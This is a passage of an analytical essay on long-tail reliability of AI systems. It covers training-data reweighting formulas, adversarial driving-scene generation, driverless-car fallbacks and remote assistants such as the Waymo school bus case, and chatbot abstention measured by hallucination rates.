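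Over the 24 months of model releases in the study, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Even the newest agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well but varied widely in how they handled reworded instructions. Their stated confidence became more accurate on average, but on GAIA it became no better at separating successes from failures, and in some of the newest models it became worse.

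The measures from Rabanser and colleagues are less independent of accuracy than the paper claims. To score outcome consistency, they take the share p̂ of runs that succeed on each task and average (2p̂ − 1)² across tasks. A task that succeeds in all five runs or in none scores 1, and one that succeeds in four or in one scores 0.36. If an agent's accuracy is 70%, its average can be anywhere from 0.16 to 1. At 95% accuracy it must be at least 0.81, so a sufficiently capable agent is consistent by definition. The predictability score also depends on accuracy, since an agent that always reports complete confidence gets a score equal to its accuracy. Rising accuracy should therefore have pulled the overall score up, which makes the lack of progress on GAIA more surprising.

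The overall score also includes things that many users would not care about. Consistency makes up a third of the score, but only a third of the consistency portion measures whether the agent gets the same result each time. The rest measures whether it takes the same actions and uses similar amounts of time and money. An agent that always books the right flight but searches in a different order each time loses points. The low consistency of outcomes is therefore stronger evidence of unreliability than the overall score.

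Safety improved more clearly. The newest models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench, and most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But 26 tasks are too few to reveal rare failures. By the rule of three, an agent that broke no rules on any of them could still break a rule in about 11% of similar tasks. Running each task five times does little to lower that figure, because the repeats are not independent tests.

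## Changing the training data to favour rare cases

Developers can train a system on rare situations more often than it meets them in use. If hand-held stop signs appear in one road scene in ten million, a developer can include them in one training scene in a thousand. Developers can search old recordings for more examples, repeat or reweight the few they have, or generate new ones. Each method strengthens the weak training signal from rare examples. By the noise formula derived earlier, a type of situation that is ten times as common in training takes a hundredth as many steps to learn.

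### The best mix of examples

Novikov works out how far to go, again for a learner that masters a type after one example. Suppose type k has frequency p(k) in use, and the developer chooses its frequency q(k) in a training set of D examples. The share of inputs that the learner will then handle in use is

Σ p(k) · [1 − (1 − q(k))^D]

At the best mix, moving a little training from one type to another gains nothing, so p(k) · (1 − q(k))^(D−1) has the same value for every type that gets any training. With K types, this gives

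q(k) = 1 − (K − 1) · p(k)^(−a) / Σ p(j)^(−a), where a = 1/(D − 1)

If the result is negative for the rarest types, they get no examples, and the developer applies the formula to the rest.

If two types make up 99% and 1% of inputs and the budget is 11 examples, then a = 0.1 and the formula gives the rare type 39% of the training. The learner then fails on 0.0075% of inputs. If the training set instead copied the frequencies in use, it would probably contain no example of the rare type, and the learner would fail on 0.90% of inputs, about 120 times as many.

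The advice reverses when the training budget is small. Novikov considers four types with frequencies of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. With five examples, the best mix leaves out the rarest type. With 20, that type gets 20% of the training, and with very many, all four types get equal shares. Novikov concludes that a developer with a limited budget should ignore the rarest situations, contrary to the common practice of including a few examples of everything.

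That conclusion depends on counting all failures equally. If some do more harm than others, the same formula applies with p(k) standing for frequency times harm. A 5% type whose failures do ten times as much harm then gets as many examples as the 50% type. Novikov also notes that dropping rare types is no longer optimal if the learner forgets, because those types then need regular repetition.

The same condition gives the best achievable result for an infinite Zipf list. When every q(k) is small, type k should get about ln(p(k)/p(m)) examples, where m is the rank of the rarest type that gets any. Adding these up gives a total budget of D ≈ s · m examples, so the number of types covered grows in proportion to the budget. The share of inputs left unlearned then falls as D^(−(s−1)), compared with D^(−(1−1/s)) when the training data has the same mix as the inputs seen in use.

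| Zipf exponent | Examples for 1% unlearned, copying use | Best mix | Examples for 0.1% unlearned, copying use | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,800 | 240 | 480,000 | 2,400 |
| 1.5 | 830,000 | 20,000 | 830 million | 2 million |
| 1.25 | 15 billion | 180 million | 1.5 quadrillion | 1.8 trillion |

Choosing the mix therefore makes the growth factor in training data for each extra nine ten times smaller, whatever the exponent. But these figures assume that the developer knows every type and can get an example of it on demand. For s = 1.5 and 1% unlearned, someone has to find or make examples of about 13,000 types, the rarest of which turns up once in four million inputs.

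### Searching fleet recordings

A large fleet records far more driving than people can label. Developers use software to pick out clips that probably show something rare, have people check them, and train on those that pass. This reduces labelling and computing, but the fleet must still drive just as far to encounter each rare case. If it encounters a situation 20 times a year, the search can find at most 20 examples a year.

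Xu and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of Waymo's logs for rare scenes, using rules to find particular kinds, such as cut-ins and debris, and Google's Gemini model to find unusual objects. Training on these scenes raised a simple model's score on difficult driving from 7.14 to 7.22. The score depended on how closely the model followed a path that human raters had scored highly on a scale from 0 to 10. Adding more cameras then raised it to 7.30, and sampling several answers raised it to 7.39, so each of these changes helped about as much as the rare scenes. The gain from the rare scenes is small, but the training set contained only about 11 hours of driving.

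A model used to find new training data for itself can miss the cases it fails to recognise. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes a collision-warning model for dashcams. Its developers ran an early version over millions of drives, and people checked the clips that it rated as risky. But if the model overlooked a danger, it would give the clip a low rating and nobody would see it. The developers therefore ran a second search by description, for animal crossings, fog, snow and junctions at night. The two searches increased the number of labelled videos from 40,000 to 178,500, but the number of positive examples, in which the model should raise an alarm, rose only from 20,000 to 24,100.

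Developers also have to decide which events to search for. Liu and Feng, who propose training on critical events alone, warn that the network needs both crashes and near misses in which the car avoided a crash, because otherwise it would be trained only on failures.

### Giving rare examples more weight

A developer can multiply the loss on existing rare examples instead of finding more. If a type makes up one example in a million, a weight of 10,000 makes it count for about 1% of the training. Novikov cites experiments in which the best weights lay between no reweighting and equal total weight for every type, and moved towards equal weight as the data grew, as the formula predicts.

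Giving rare examples extra weight adds no new information and magnifies labelling mistakes. Suppose a dataset of five million clips contains five hand-held stop signs, and annotators wrongly give that label to one in a million of the other clips, or about five. About half of the heavily weighted examples are then mislabelled. Even if every label is correct, the network may memorise the five scenes.

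Boosting, a classic method by Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, automates the choice of weights. The developer trains a model, finds the examples it gets wrong, gives them more weight and trains again. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives two reasons why boosting works poorly for driving. A mislabelled example can disrupt training, because a good model's correct answer keeps counting as an error and the example's weight keeps growing. Boosting also only reweights examples already in the training set, which may hold too few variations of a rare situation.

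### Generating scenes that the fleet never recorded

Simulated scenes can supply those variations. In a simple replay of a recording, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements even if the car under training brakes or swerves. In a closed-loop simulation, they react to the car, so it can try an action and learn from the result. Developers usually train the car this way using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes and penalises bad ones.

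In February 2026, Waymo introduced a world model, a network that generates simulated surroundings as the car moves through them (Waymo, 2026). It produces camera images and lidar data (distances measured by laser). Because Waymo built it on Genie 3, which Google DeepMind had trained on a very large and varied collection of videos, the model can show things the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road layout or describe a scene in words. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

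An automated critic then judges the driving. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two training loops. In simulation, the critic helps train the driving model by reinforcement learning. On real roads, the critic flags poor driving, software generates better behaviour for the same events, and the model is retrained on that behaviour. Waymo tests the retrained model in simulation before releasing it. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of miles in simulation.

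Waymo has not reported a measured gain from either the world model or the critic. Its crash record is good, but that reflects everything the company does, from sensors to maps. One of the clips it published in February shows a flooded cul-de-sac. Two months later, one of its cars drove into the flooded road in San Antonio. Nobody outside the company knows whether it had trained the car on such scenes. A realistic picture of a flood is not enough for training, because somebody also has to decide what the car should do there.

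The best published measurement comes from *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz. Two open driving networks, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, crashed often in a simulator full of dangerous encounters. In about 96% of those crashes, the network had detected the other vehicle but still planned a bad path. The team therefore retrained only the part that plans the path.

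They first built a stand-in for each network, which took little computation and used vehicle positions instead of images. With it, they calculated how another vehicle should move to cause a crash. A search program kept attacks that differed in timing and angle, to avoid finding the same weakness repeatedly. A geometric solver then looked for a safe escape from each attack to use as the correct answer in training, and the team discarded the 15% of attacks that had none. For each network, they turned 50 of the remaining attacks into realistic video and mixed it with ordinary driving. Finding and rendering the scenes took about 100 GPU-hours per network.

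The table shows how often each network crashed in the simulator after training on 50 scenes of different kinds.

| Scenes added to training | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recoveries from the car's own deviations | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted hazards | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Near misses aimed at no particular network | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Attacks aimed at the other network | 15.7% | 30.8% |
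| Attacks aimed at the same network | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Scenes aimed at a network's own weaknesses helped it most. Part of their advantage over scripted hazards came from the better escape manoeuvres paired with them. When Seyam and colleagues paired the scripted hazards with manoeuvres from their solver too, DiffusionDrive's crash rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%. The remaining 11.6 percentage points of the advantage came from targeting the network's weaknesses.

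The best result adds only about a third of a nine, in scenes with one hostile vehicle each and no attacking pedestrians or cyclists. It also comes from a simulator, so it does not show how much safer either network would be on a road.

### Scenario boosting

Mobileye has proposed a version of boosting that works on named situations instead of single examples. Ordinary training minimises the expected loss over all driving, and classic boosting targets the largest loss on any one example. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's objective for scenario boosting is

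min over θ, max over s in S, of E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

Here θ is the network's parameters, and ℓ is the loss when the network f_θ receives input x and the right answer is y. S is a set of scenarios described in words, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and G(s) is a source of variations on scenario s. Training aims to reduce the network's average loss on the worst scenario, while an adversary searches for a worse one.

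Suppose a pedestrian detector has a loss of 0.1 on ordinary scenes, 3 on scenes with partly hidden pedestrians, and 10 on one mislabelled frame. If hidden pedestrians appear in one scene in 100,000, those scenes add only 0.00003 to the average loss, so ordinary training does little to reduce the loss on them. Classic boosting gives the most weight to the mislabelled frame, which has the highest loss. Scenario boosting gives more weight to the scenes with hidden pedestrians and not to the mislabelled frame, because the detector does well on other scenes that resemble that frame.

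The adversary is Meteor, an AI agent that searches millions of hours of driving. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, has given every clip a written description and scores for qualities such as visibility and rarity. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua follow one case through the process:

1. The detector misses a pedestrian, and Meteor proposes a cause: the detector relies on seeing a head, torso and legs together, and underrates people when something hides one of these.
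2. Meteor writes search queries such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood".
3. It retrieves matching scenes, ranks them and picks the most informative.
4. It runs the detector on them. If the loss is significantly worse than average, it accepts the failure as reproducible.
5. The detector trains on these scenes, and Meteor looks for the next failure.

If there are too few real scenes, a generator called Genario makes more, varying the weather, light and position of obstacles. Mobileye introduces both tools in *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) but reports no measured gain from either. Neither article gives failure rates before and after retraining.

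The reproducibility test shows that a weakness exists but not that Meteor has found its cause. Partly hidden pedestrians are hard to detect for many reasons, so a search for them will probably return scenes with above-average loss even if the explanation about legs is wrong. Training on these scenes can still help, but a wrong explanation could lead Genario to vary the wrong things.

A bigger difficulty is that the maximum ignores frequency. Mobileye's examples of scenes from the tail include an aeroplane on the road. If the network does worse on aeroplanes than on hidden pedestrians, training under this objective prioritises aeroplanes, even though a car may never meet one. Novikov's formula with a small budget does the opposite and drops the rarest situations. Weighting each scenario by its frequency and the harm it does would avoid both extremes, but frequency and harm would both have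 to be estimated. Scenario boosting also needs a check like the one for escapes in Seyam and colleagues' method, because a scene that no driver could survive would otherwise remain the worst scenario forever.

### What rare-scene benchmarks have found

In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) made 3,181 test cases by editing hazards such as collapsed road surfaces and suddenly appearing pedestrians into real scenes from nuScenes. Seven driving models planned a path through the danger zone in 78% to 92% of cases, and adding the hazard changed their planned positions by only 1.3 to 2.2 metres on average. The models clearly responded too little to the hazards, but the percentages are not crash rates, because each test looks at a single plan, while a moving car keeps making new ones and might still stop.

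Wagner and colleagues tested models on a thousand unusual scenes, including road closures and accidents. Models that write out their reasoning before acting generally did better than those that don't. The best scored 5.06, compared with 3.52 for the best conventional model, although one reasoning model scored only 3.13. Most averages fell between 3 and 5, which corresponds to ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed. In 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model, at least one described action differed from what the model then did, and the described action was usually better. This agrees with Seyam and colleagues' finding that models often fail by choosing the wrong action after interpreting the scene correctly.

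In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for rare decisions instead of rare objects when they collected 20,000 clips from the driverless car company Motional. An unusual object counted only if it changed how the car had to drive. They found that training a model on explanations of driving decisions improved its planning even when the model no longer wrote explanations.

Most of an apparent gain from adding rare scenes can come from extra training on ordinary data. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned videos from a single front camera into views from a full set of cameras, and used them to train an existing driving model. Extra training on randomly chosen clips cut the model's crash rate on rare scenes from 59% to 11%, and adding rare clips, either real or partly generated, cut it to zero. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 18 test scenes,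 so the drop from 11% to zero is a difference of two crashes.

### Scenes that nobody can describe

Generating scenes from descriptions will miss the most dangerous situations if nobody has imagined them. A developer can request an elephant in the road, for example, only after thinking of that possibility. Mobileye's approach has this limit by design. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as one that the agent can name, and Meteor excludes "black swans", combinations of conditions too unusual to recur.

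Automatic search only partly answers the objection. In Seyam and colleagues' experiments, the program found cut-ins and head-on attacks without anyone specifying them, but it could move only one vehicle, so it could never find the hand-held stop sign. Waymo's world model can draw on videos from outside the company's fleet, but an engineer still has to ask for a scene. Meteor starts from failures and writes its own descriptions, but somebody must first have recorded and labelled such a failure.

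How much this matters depends on how many situations there are. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the tail huge but "enumerable", while Koopman considers it infinite for practical purposes. Mobileye could test these two views by applying the Good-Turing estimate to the scenarios that Meteor finds.

### Whether synthetic data thins the tail

Dohmatob and colleagues warned in 2024 that synthetic data can make rare cases even rarer. Suppose a generator learns from n real examples of a Zipf distribution and can reproduce only the types it has seen. A second system trained on its output will never see the types the generator missed, however much output there is. For s = 1.5 and n = 830,000, the formula for the unseen share shows that those types make up 1% of inputs, so even a billion synthetic examples cannot bring the second system's unseen share below 1%.

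Repeating the process makes the loss worse. Suppose each new generator trains only on n examples from the previous one and reproduces their frequencies exactly. A type that appears once in the original data has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round and a 73% chance of being gone after five.

This argument applies when a generator imitates its training data and its output replaces that data. Mobileye and Waymo instead generate rare scenes on purpose, and Waymo's generator learned from videos that its fleet did not record. If a developer adds synthetic scenes to the real ones and keeps both, no type of scene disappears. However, variation can still disappear within each type. A generator that has seen few road workers may produce a thousand hand-held stop signs, all clearly visible and at the same height. The car would then learn that version and miss a sign that a worker holds low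 beside a van.

*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that a program searching for dangerous scenes can produce physically implausible ones, so better results on them need not reduce real risk. It also notes that the field has no standard way to measure how much of the tail such scenes cover. Developers can keep some real rare scenes out of training and test on those, but they may have no real examples of the rarest situations.

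### What gains on rare cases cost elsewhere

More training on rare scenes can make a system worse at ordinary ones, or at other rare ones. In a small example, *CriticalScenes* (2026) trained SparseDrive on 100 real and 100 generated scenes. The model's driving in simulation was best after only two passes through the data and then deteriorated. A change can also cause failures where nobody expects them, as with Waymo's school bus failures, which began after an update to another part of the software.

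Training on extra examples of a hazard also teaches a system to expect it more often than it occurs. Suppose a hazard is present in one scene in 10,000, and a faint shape in the distance is 100 times as likely to appear if the hazard is there. The chance that the shape is the hazard is about 1%. If a developer makes the hazard 100 times as common in training, the system learns to put that chance at about 50%, and it may brake for shadows. The developer can correct for this by dividing the system's odds by about 100, but only if the system produces probabilities and the developer knows how much more common the hazard was in training than in reality.

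These costs are often avoidable. Seyam and colleagues kept their generated scenes to about 14% of the training samples and left the perception part of each network unchanged. On ordinary driving, both networks collided slightly less often than before, although SparseDrive's planned path was on average about 10% further from the human driver's. *M4World* (2026) added 500 synthetic clips of a tree-hauling truck to 50,000 real clips. The resulting detector found the truck more often and did about as well as before on ordinary objects.

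Those are tests of one repair at a time. If a developer makes 1,000 repairs and each has a 1% chance of breaking something that used to work, about ten will break something. If what breaks is rare, average performance over ordinary driving will not show it, so the developer has to rerun the tests for every earlier repair after each new one.

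## Handling situations the system has not learned

Whatever training data a developer chooses, there will be situations the system has not learned. A service can still be acceptable if it rarely encounters them, detects them when it does, and responds safely, such as by stopping, declining to answer or asking a person.

Noticing is usually the weak point. Suppose a system cannot handle a share u of its inputs, notices a share d of those, and has a fallback that works with probability h. The share of inputs that still go wrong is

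u · (1 − d·h)

If u is 1%, d is 90% and h is 99%, the failure rate is 0.11%, so the fallback adds almost one nine of reliability. For a Zipf tail with s = 1.5, gaining that nine through training would take about 1,000 times as much data. Improving the fallback further would barely help, because even a perfect one leaves the 0.1% of inputs that the system has not learned and does not detect. Reducing the failure rate to 0.01% would require a d of at least 99%.

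### Restricting where a system operates

Waymo classes its cars as Level 4 on the car industry's scale of automation. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Level 4 car does all the driving itself, but only in certain areas or conditions, and it has to reach a safe stop on its own if something fails.

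A restriction works well when the difficult situations cluster in conditions the company can recognise. Suppose snow accounts for 2% of a city's driving and half of the situations a car cannot handle. Parking the fleet when it snows avoids half of those situations and gives up 2% of the driving. But a hand-held stop sign or a patch of spilled oil can turn up on any street on any day, so no boundary on a map will exclude it. Restrictions therefore help more with out-of-distribution conditions than with situations that are rare within ordinary driving.

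A fixed boundary can also create a new hazard when nearby roads don't let the car turn back before reaching it. In early March 2026, roadworks in Miami led a Waymo car to the edge of its permitted area, according to a passenger's account reported by Understanding AI. The car braked hard and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp, where it stayed for 45 minutes until a tow truck came. Several drivers had to swerve around it. Waymo conceded that the event fell short of its standards.

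### Checking every plan

While a car drives within its permitted area, a second program can check each plan before the car carries it out. Koopman described such an arrangement in the 2018 NASA talk. The "doer" generates the plans and can be a neural network that nobody fully understands. The "checker" is conventional software, simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. If a plan would take the car outside a region engineers have defined as safe, the checker triggers a safety response, such as braking. Safety depends entirely on the checker, so the doer does not have to meet the same standard.

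A checker might, for example, require that the car can always stop within the clear road ahead. At speed v, with a delay t before the brakes act and a deceleration a, the stopping distance is

v·t + v²/(2a)

At 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), with a half-second delay and a cautious assumption of 6 m/s² braking, the car needs 26 metres to stop. On a dry road it might brake at 8 m/s² and stop in 22 metres, so the checker would block some safe plans. Koopman recommends accepting this because a simple safe region that is too small is easier to verify than an exact one.

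Such a rule covers a large part of the tail at once. It applies equally to a sofa or an elephant in the road, as long as the sensors detect that something is there. But if the perception software misses a cyclist 20 metres ahead and reports 60 metres of clear road, the checker will calculate correctly from that figure and approve the plan. Koopman's slides show detectors missing a real cyclist and a person standing next to a light pole. Koopman recommends the doer/checker arrangement for planning, but puts only question marks beside perception that relies on machine learning.

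Separate sensors would catch some of these errors. Lidar detects a solid object whether or not a network has recognised it, but it cannot show what the object means. The road past a stopped school bus is often physically clear, and so is a closed lane behind a row of cones.

In August 2026, Waymo described an independent validation layer that checks every path its main driving software proposes. The layer applies limits from physics and traffic law, and it blocks a path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Unlike Koopman's checker, it is an AI system, so it can apply rules that depend on understanding the scene. But it can also have rare failures of its own, and engineers cannot rule these out by inspecting the code, because the layer is not a short program.

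The layer helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the main software. Suppose the main software proposes a dangerous path in one scene out of 10,000, and the layer misses 1% of dangerous paths. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through in one scene out of a million. If half of the dangerous paths come from a misreading that both share, one gets through in about one scene out of 20,000, 50 times as often. Waymo's description does not include how often the layer blocks a dangerous path or misses one. The layer did not prevent the 11 entries into closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9, 2026.

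### Stopping

A car that blocks its own plan usually stops. The car on US 101 in October 2025 did so because it was not cleared for freeways. It stopped about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, in a lane with no shoulder, on a rainy morning. Four vehicles joined the freeway and got around it. After two minutes and 18 seconds, a crash sent a pickup truck through the railing. Two people in the truck complained of back pain but declined to go to hospital.

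The car's fallback was to stop, which created the hazard. A route check could have caught the routing error before the car reached the ramp. Once the car was on the freeway, continuing to the next exit might have been safer than stopping, even though the company had not cleared the car to do so.

Other companies have similar fallbacks. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Senator Edward Markey that if one of Aurora's driverless lorries requests help and gets no response, it will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The lorry can only pull off if there is somewhere to do so.

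Even after a collision, neither staying put nor moving is always right. The Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a woman because it pulled over after stopping. In November 2025, a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, and the car ran over his foot. It then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until the emergency services lifted it off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more cautious about moving after a crash because of what happened to Cruise. That caution is usually right, but it was wrong here. A car has to understand the scene to choose a safe fallback, so this choice also involves rare cases that the car may not have learned to handle.

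### Asking a person

People can supply some of that understanding from a distance. Koopman regards remote assistants as essential to any robotaxi service outside tightly limited conditions, and sets four conditions for relying on them:

1. The car has to recognise when it needs help.
2. The assistant has to understand the situation, including what happened before the request.
3. The assistant needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to resolve it.
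4. The assistant has to be right, because the car often cannot detect a wrong answer.

Koopman thinks that every driverless car incident in the news is a failure of one of these. This is not a strong claim, because the first covers any mistake a car makes on its own, but the list is useful for working out what went wrong.

The first condition is hard to meet because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A developer can compensate by making the car request help more readily. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is beyond the car's ability. If the software detects 90% of these scenes and also flags one ordinary scene in 1,000 by mistake, assistants get about 11 requests per 10,000 scenes, and about one of them is for a scene the car can't handle. If detecting 99% means flagging one ordinary scene in 100, they get about 101 requests, still with only about one for a scene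 the car can't handle. This costs more and could make assistants less alert, because nearly every scene they see is harmless.

Waymo has chosen to have its cars request human help readily. According to the company's letter to Markey, the cars sometimes request help even when they could proceed confidently, and they resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers.

On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin approached a school bus that had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

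The second condition, the fourth or both had failed. The assistant may have misunderstood the question, pressed the wrong button or had a poor view, although it was daylight and the weather was clear. The NTSB's preliminary account, from March 2026, does not settle which. In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the pictures. Neither looks like a good explanation. Waymo's assistants without American licences work in the Philippines, and its median one-way delay to American centres is about 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when the bus is standing still.

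All seven companies that Markey questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The senator's office is right to argue that the Austin case casts doubt on this. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist in the way, but it cannot check an answer about something it could not determine itself. As Koopman explains, if a car requests help because it cannot tell whether a traffic light is red, it has no way to detect a wrong answer.

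A company could make such errors rarer by letting the car move only after two assistants have independently answered "no" to the school bus question. A single "yes" would keep the car waiting, because a wrong "yes" causes only a short delay, while a wrong "no" could kill a child. If each assistant wrongly answers "no" once in 1,000 times and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in a million times. The real gain would be smaller, because both people would be looking at the same pictures.

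Waymo relies mainly on training and supervision. It tests assistants on each type of request before they handle it, retrains them every six months, and withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake. In 2025, before the error in Austin, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and found that it followed the industry's best practice. Waymo also measures assistants' accuracy and speed, and measuring speed could discourage them from looking carefully.

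Five human drivers passed the same bus, four before the Waymo started moving and one just behind it, so the remote assistant did no worse than most of the drivers at the scene. But a remote assistant's wrong answer matters more if the whole pool of assistants gets the same confusing question day after day.

The freeway stop shows why the third condition matters. Waymo's assistants reply in seconds on average, so two minutes and 18 seconds was enough time for advice, but it was much less clear how anyone could have acted on it. The assistants cannot drive a car remotely. Specially trained staff can use a tool to move a stopped car from the adjacent lane onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 they had used it only in training, and this stretch of road had no shoulder.

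Tesla gives its assistants more control, letting them drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Remote driving depends much more on a fast connection, and the office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous. In that time a car moves 1.3 metres at 10 mph and nearly 9 metres at 65 mph. A low speed limit therefore makes the delay more manageable, but it also means an assistant could not drive a car along a busy freeway.

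### How many assistants a fleet needs

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one for every 43 cars. About half of the company's assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines.

None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often assistants step in. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is not very informative because cars resolve most of them on their own. That argument is reasonable, but Markey had also asked how often human input changes a car's plan, and Waymo kept that confidential too.

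The staffing figures put an upper limit on how much help Waymo's cars received. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply about 706,000 minutes a week, and the fleet was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so help averaged at most about 1.8 minutes per ride. The real figure must be lower, because assistants who reply within seconds have to spend part of their time waiting, and they also do tasks such as checking whether a car is clean.

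Assistance is expensive because requests can surge. Suppose each car in a fleet of 4,000 needs one minute of help every 30 minutes. On average, about 133 assistants are busy. If the requests come at random times, 160 assistants are enough about 99% of the time. But if a power cut makes a quarter of the cars ask at once, answering them all immediately takes 1,000 assistants. With 160, the queue takes about 24 minutes to clear, because ordinary requests keep arriving.

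| Assistants on duty | Cost per year at $25 an hour | Cost per car per year | Time to clear 1,000 simultaneous requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | $35 million | $8,760 | about 24 minutes |
| 1,000 | $219 million | $54,750 | about 1 minute |

The hourly cost is an assumption, but the ratio does not depend on it. A company that staffed for the surge would pay six times as much, and most of its assistants would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. If a quarter of Waymo's fleet had requested help at once, each assistant would have had nearly 11 cars to handle at the company's February staffing. Koopman urges companies to plan for such surges, and for hurricanes and earthquakes. On-call staff could help, but only if they can start work within minutes. Otherwise the cars must be able to wait without blocking the street, or handle the most common causes of a surge without help.

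In normal operation, the number of assistants should grow more slowly than the fleet. Waymo reports that its cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves. If requests per mile fall in proportion to the unseen share, the number of assistants grows in the same way as the number of incidents in the earlier calculation. The cost of assistants per car then falls, but their total cost keeps rising.

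### Declining to answer

A chatbot's simplest fallback is to say that it does not know. The firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this with 3,000 factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines a model's hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

One measure is roughly how often a model guesses wrongly when it does not know the answer. In autumn 2026, this rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, Artificial Analysis measured 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

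The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, rather than among all questions. The firm's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it can be used to estimate how often each model was wrong overall. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22% of the questions and have declined or partly answered only 10%. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, which implies that it was right on about 59% of the questions, wrong on 5%, and declined or partly answered the other 37%. Someone who can check the answers might prefer Claude because it gets more of them right, but Gemini is better for someone who can't, because it gives fewer wrong answers.

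Comparing two different models does not show what either would lose by declining more questions, because they also differ in what they know. Comparing successive versions of one model is a fairer test. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in February that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate of 50%, down from 88% for its predecessor, with accuracy about the same at 53%. Wrong answers therefore fell from about 41% of all questions to about 24%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar drop in hallucination rate, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, again without a loss of accuracy.

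But a newer model may know more than an older one, which could hide the right answers it lost by declining. That loss can be small compared with the gain. When Kalai and colleagues made GPT-5 decline whenever its two answers to a question disagreed, it lost about one right answer for every four wrong ones it avoided.

Whether it is worth it depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, declining is worth nothing, and a wrong answer costs L. A model with a probability c of being right should answer only if

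c > L/(1 + L)

With L = 1, as in the net score, the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold is 90% with L = 9 and 99% with L = 99, which might suit a question about a drug dose, so no single hallucination rate can be best for every use.

Benchmarks can include such a penalty. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on these questions 10% of the weight in the firm's overall index, and avoiding hallucination another 5%. For a model that gets 60% of the questions right and 20% wrong, one more guess raises the index on average only if it is at least 77% likely to be right.

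A threshold works only if the model's confidence is accurate, and that confidence may be least accurate on rare subjects. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence is above 90%. Its confidence is 95% on both common and rare subjects, but it is right 95% of the time on the common ones and only 60% of the time on the rare ones. It will answer both, and 40% of its answers on the rare subjects will be wrong. Raising the threshold to 96% would prevent those errors, but the model would then decline the common questions too. This is the same difficulty as Koopman's first condition.

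### Handing over to staff

A company can also have its chatbot pass difficult conversations to human staff. The share of labour saved is usually smaller than the share of conversations the chatbot settles, because the remaining ones take longer. Suppose a company has 100,000 conversations a day, which would take staff six minutes each on average, or 10,000 hours in total. If the chatbot settles 80% of them and the remaining 20,000 take ten minutes each, staff still work 3,333 hours, so the chatbot saves about 67% of the labour rather than 80%.

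Some services sold as automated have needed people for most of their work. Presto Automation sold fast-food restaurants a supposedly autonomous system for taking drive-through orders. Workers in the Philippines oversaw most of the orders, according to Sims's *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*. This can still save money, since remote workers may earn less and one person can cover several restaurants. If each restaurant gets an order every three minutes and an order takes one minute, a worker could cover at most three restaurants, and fewer in practice because customers at different restaurants sometimes arrive at the same time. But the number of workers still grows almost in proportion to the number of orders, and automation was supposed to remove that labor cost.

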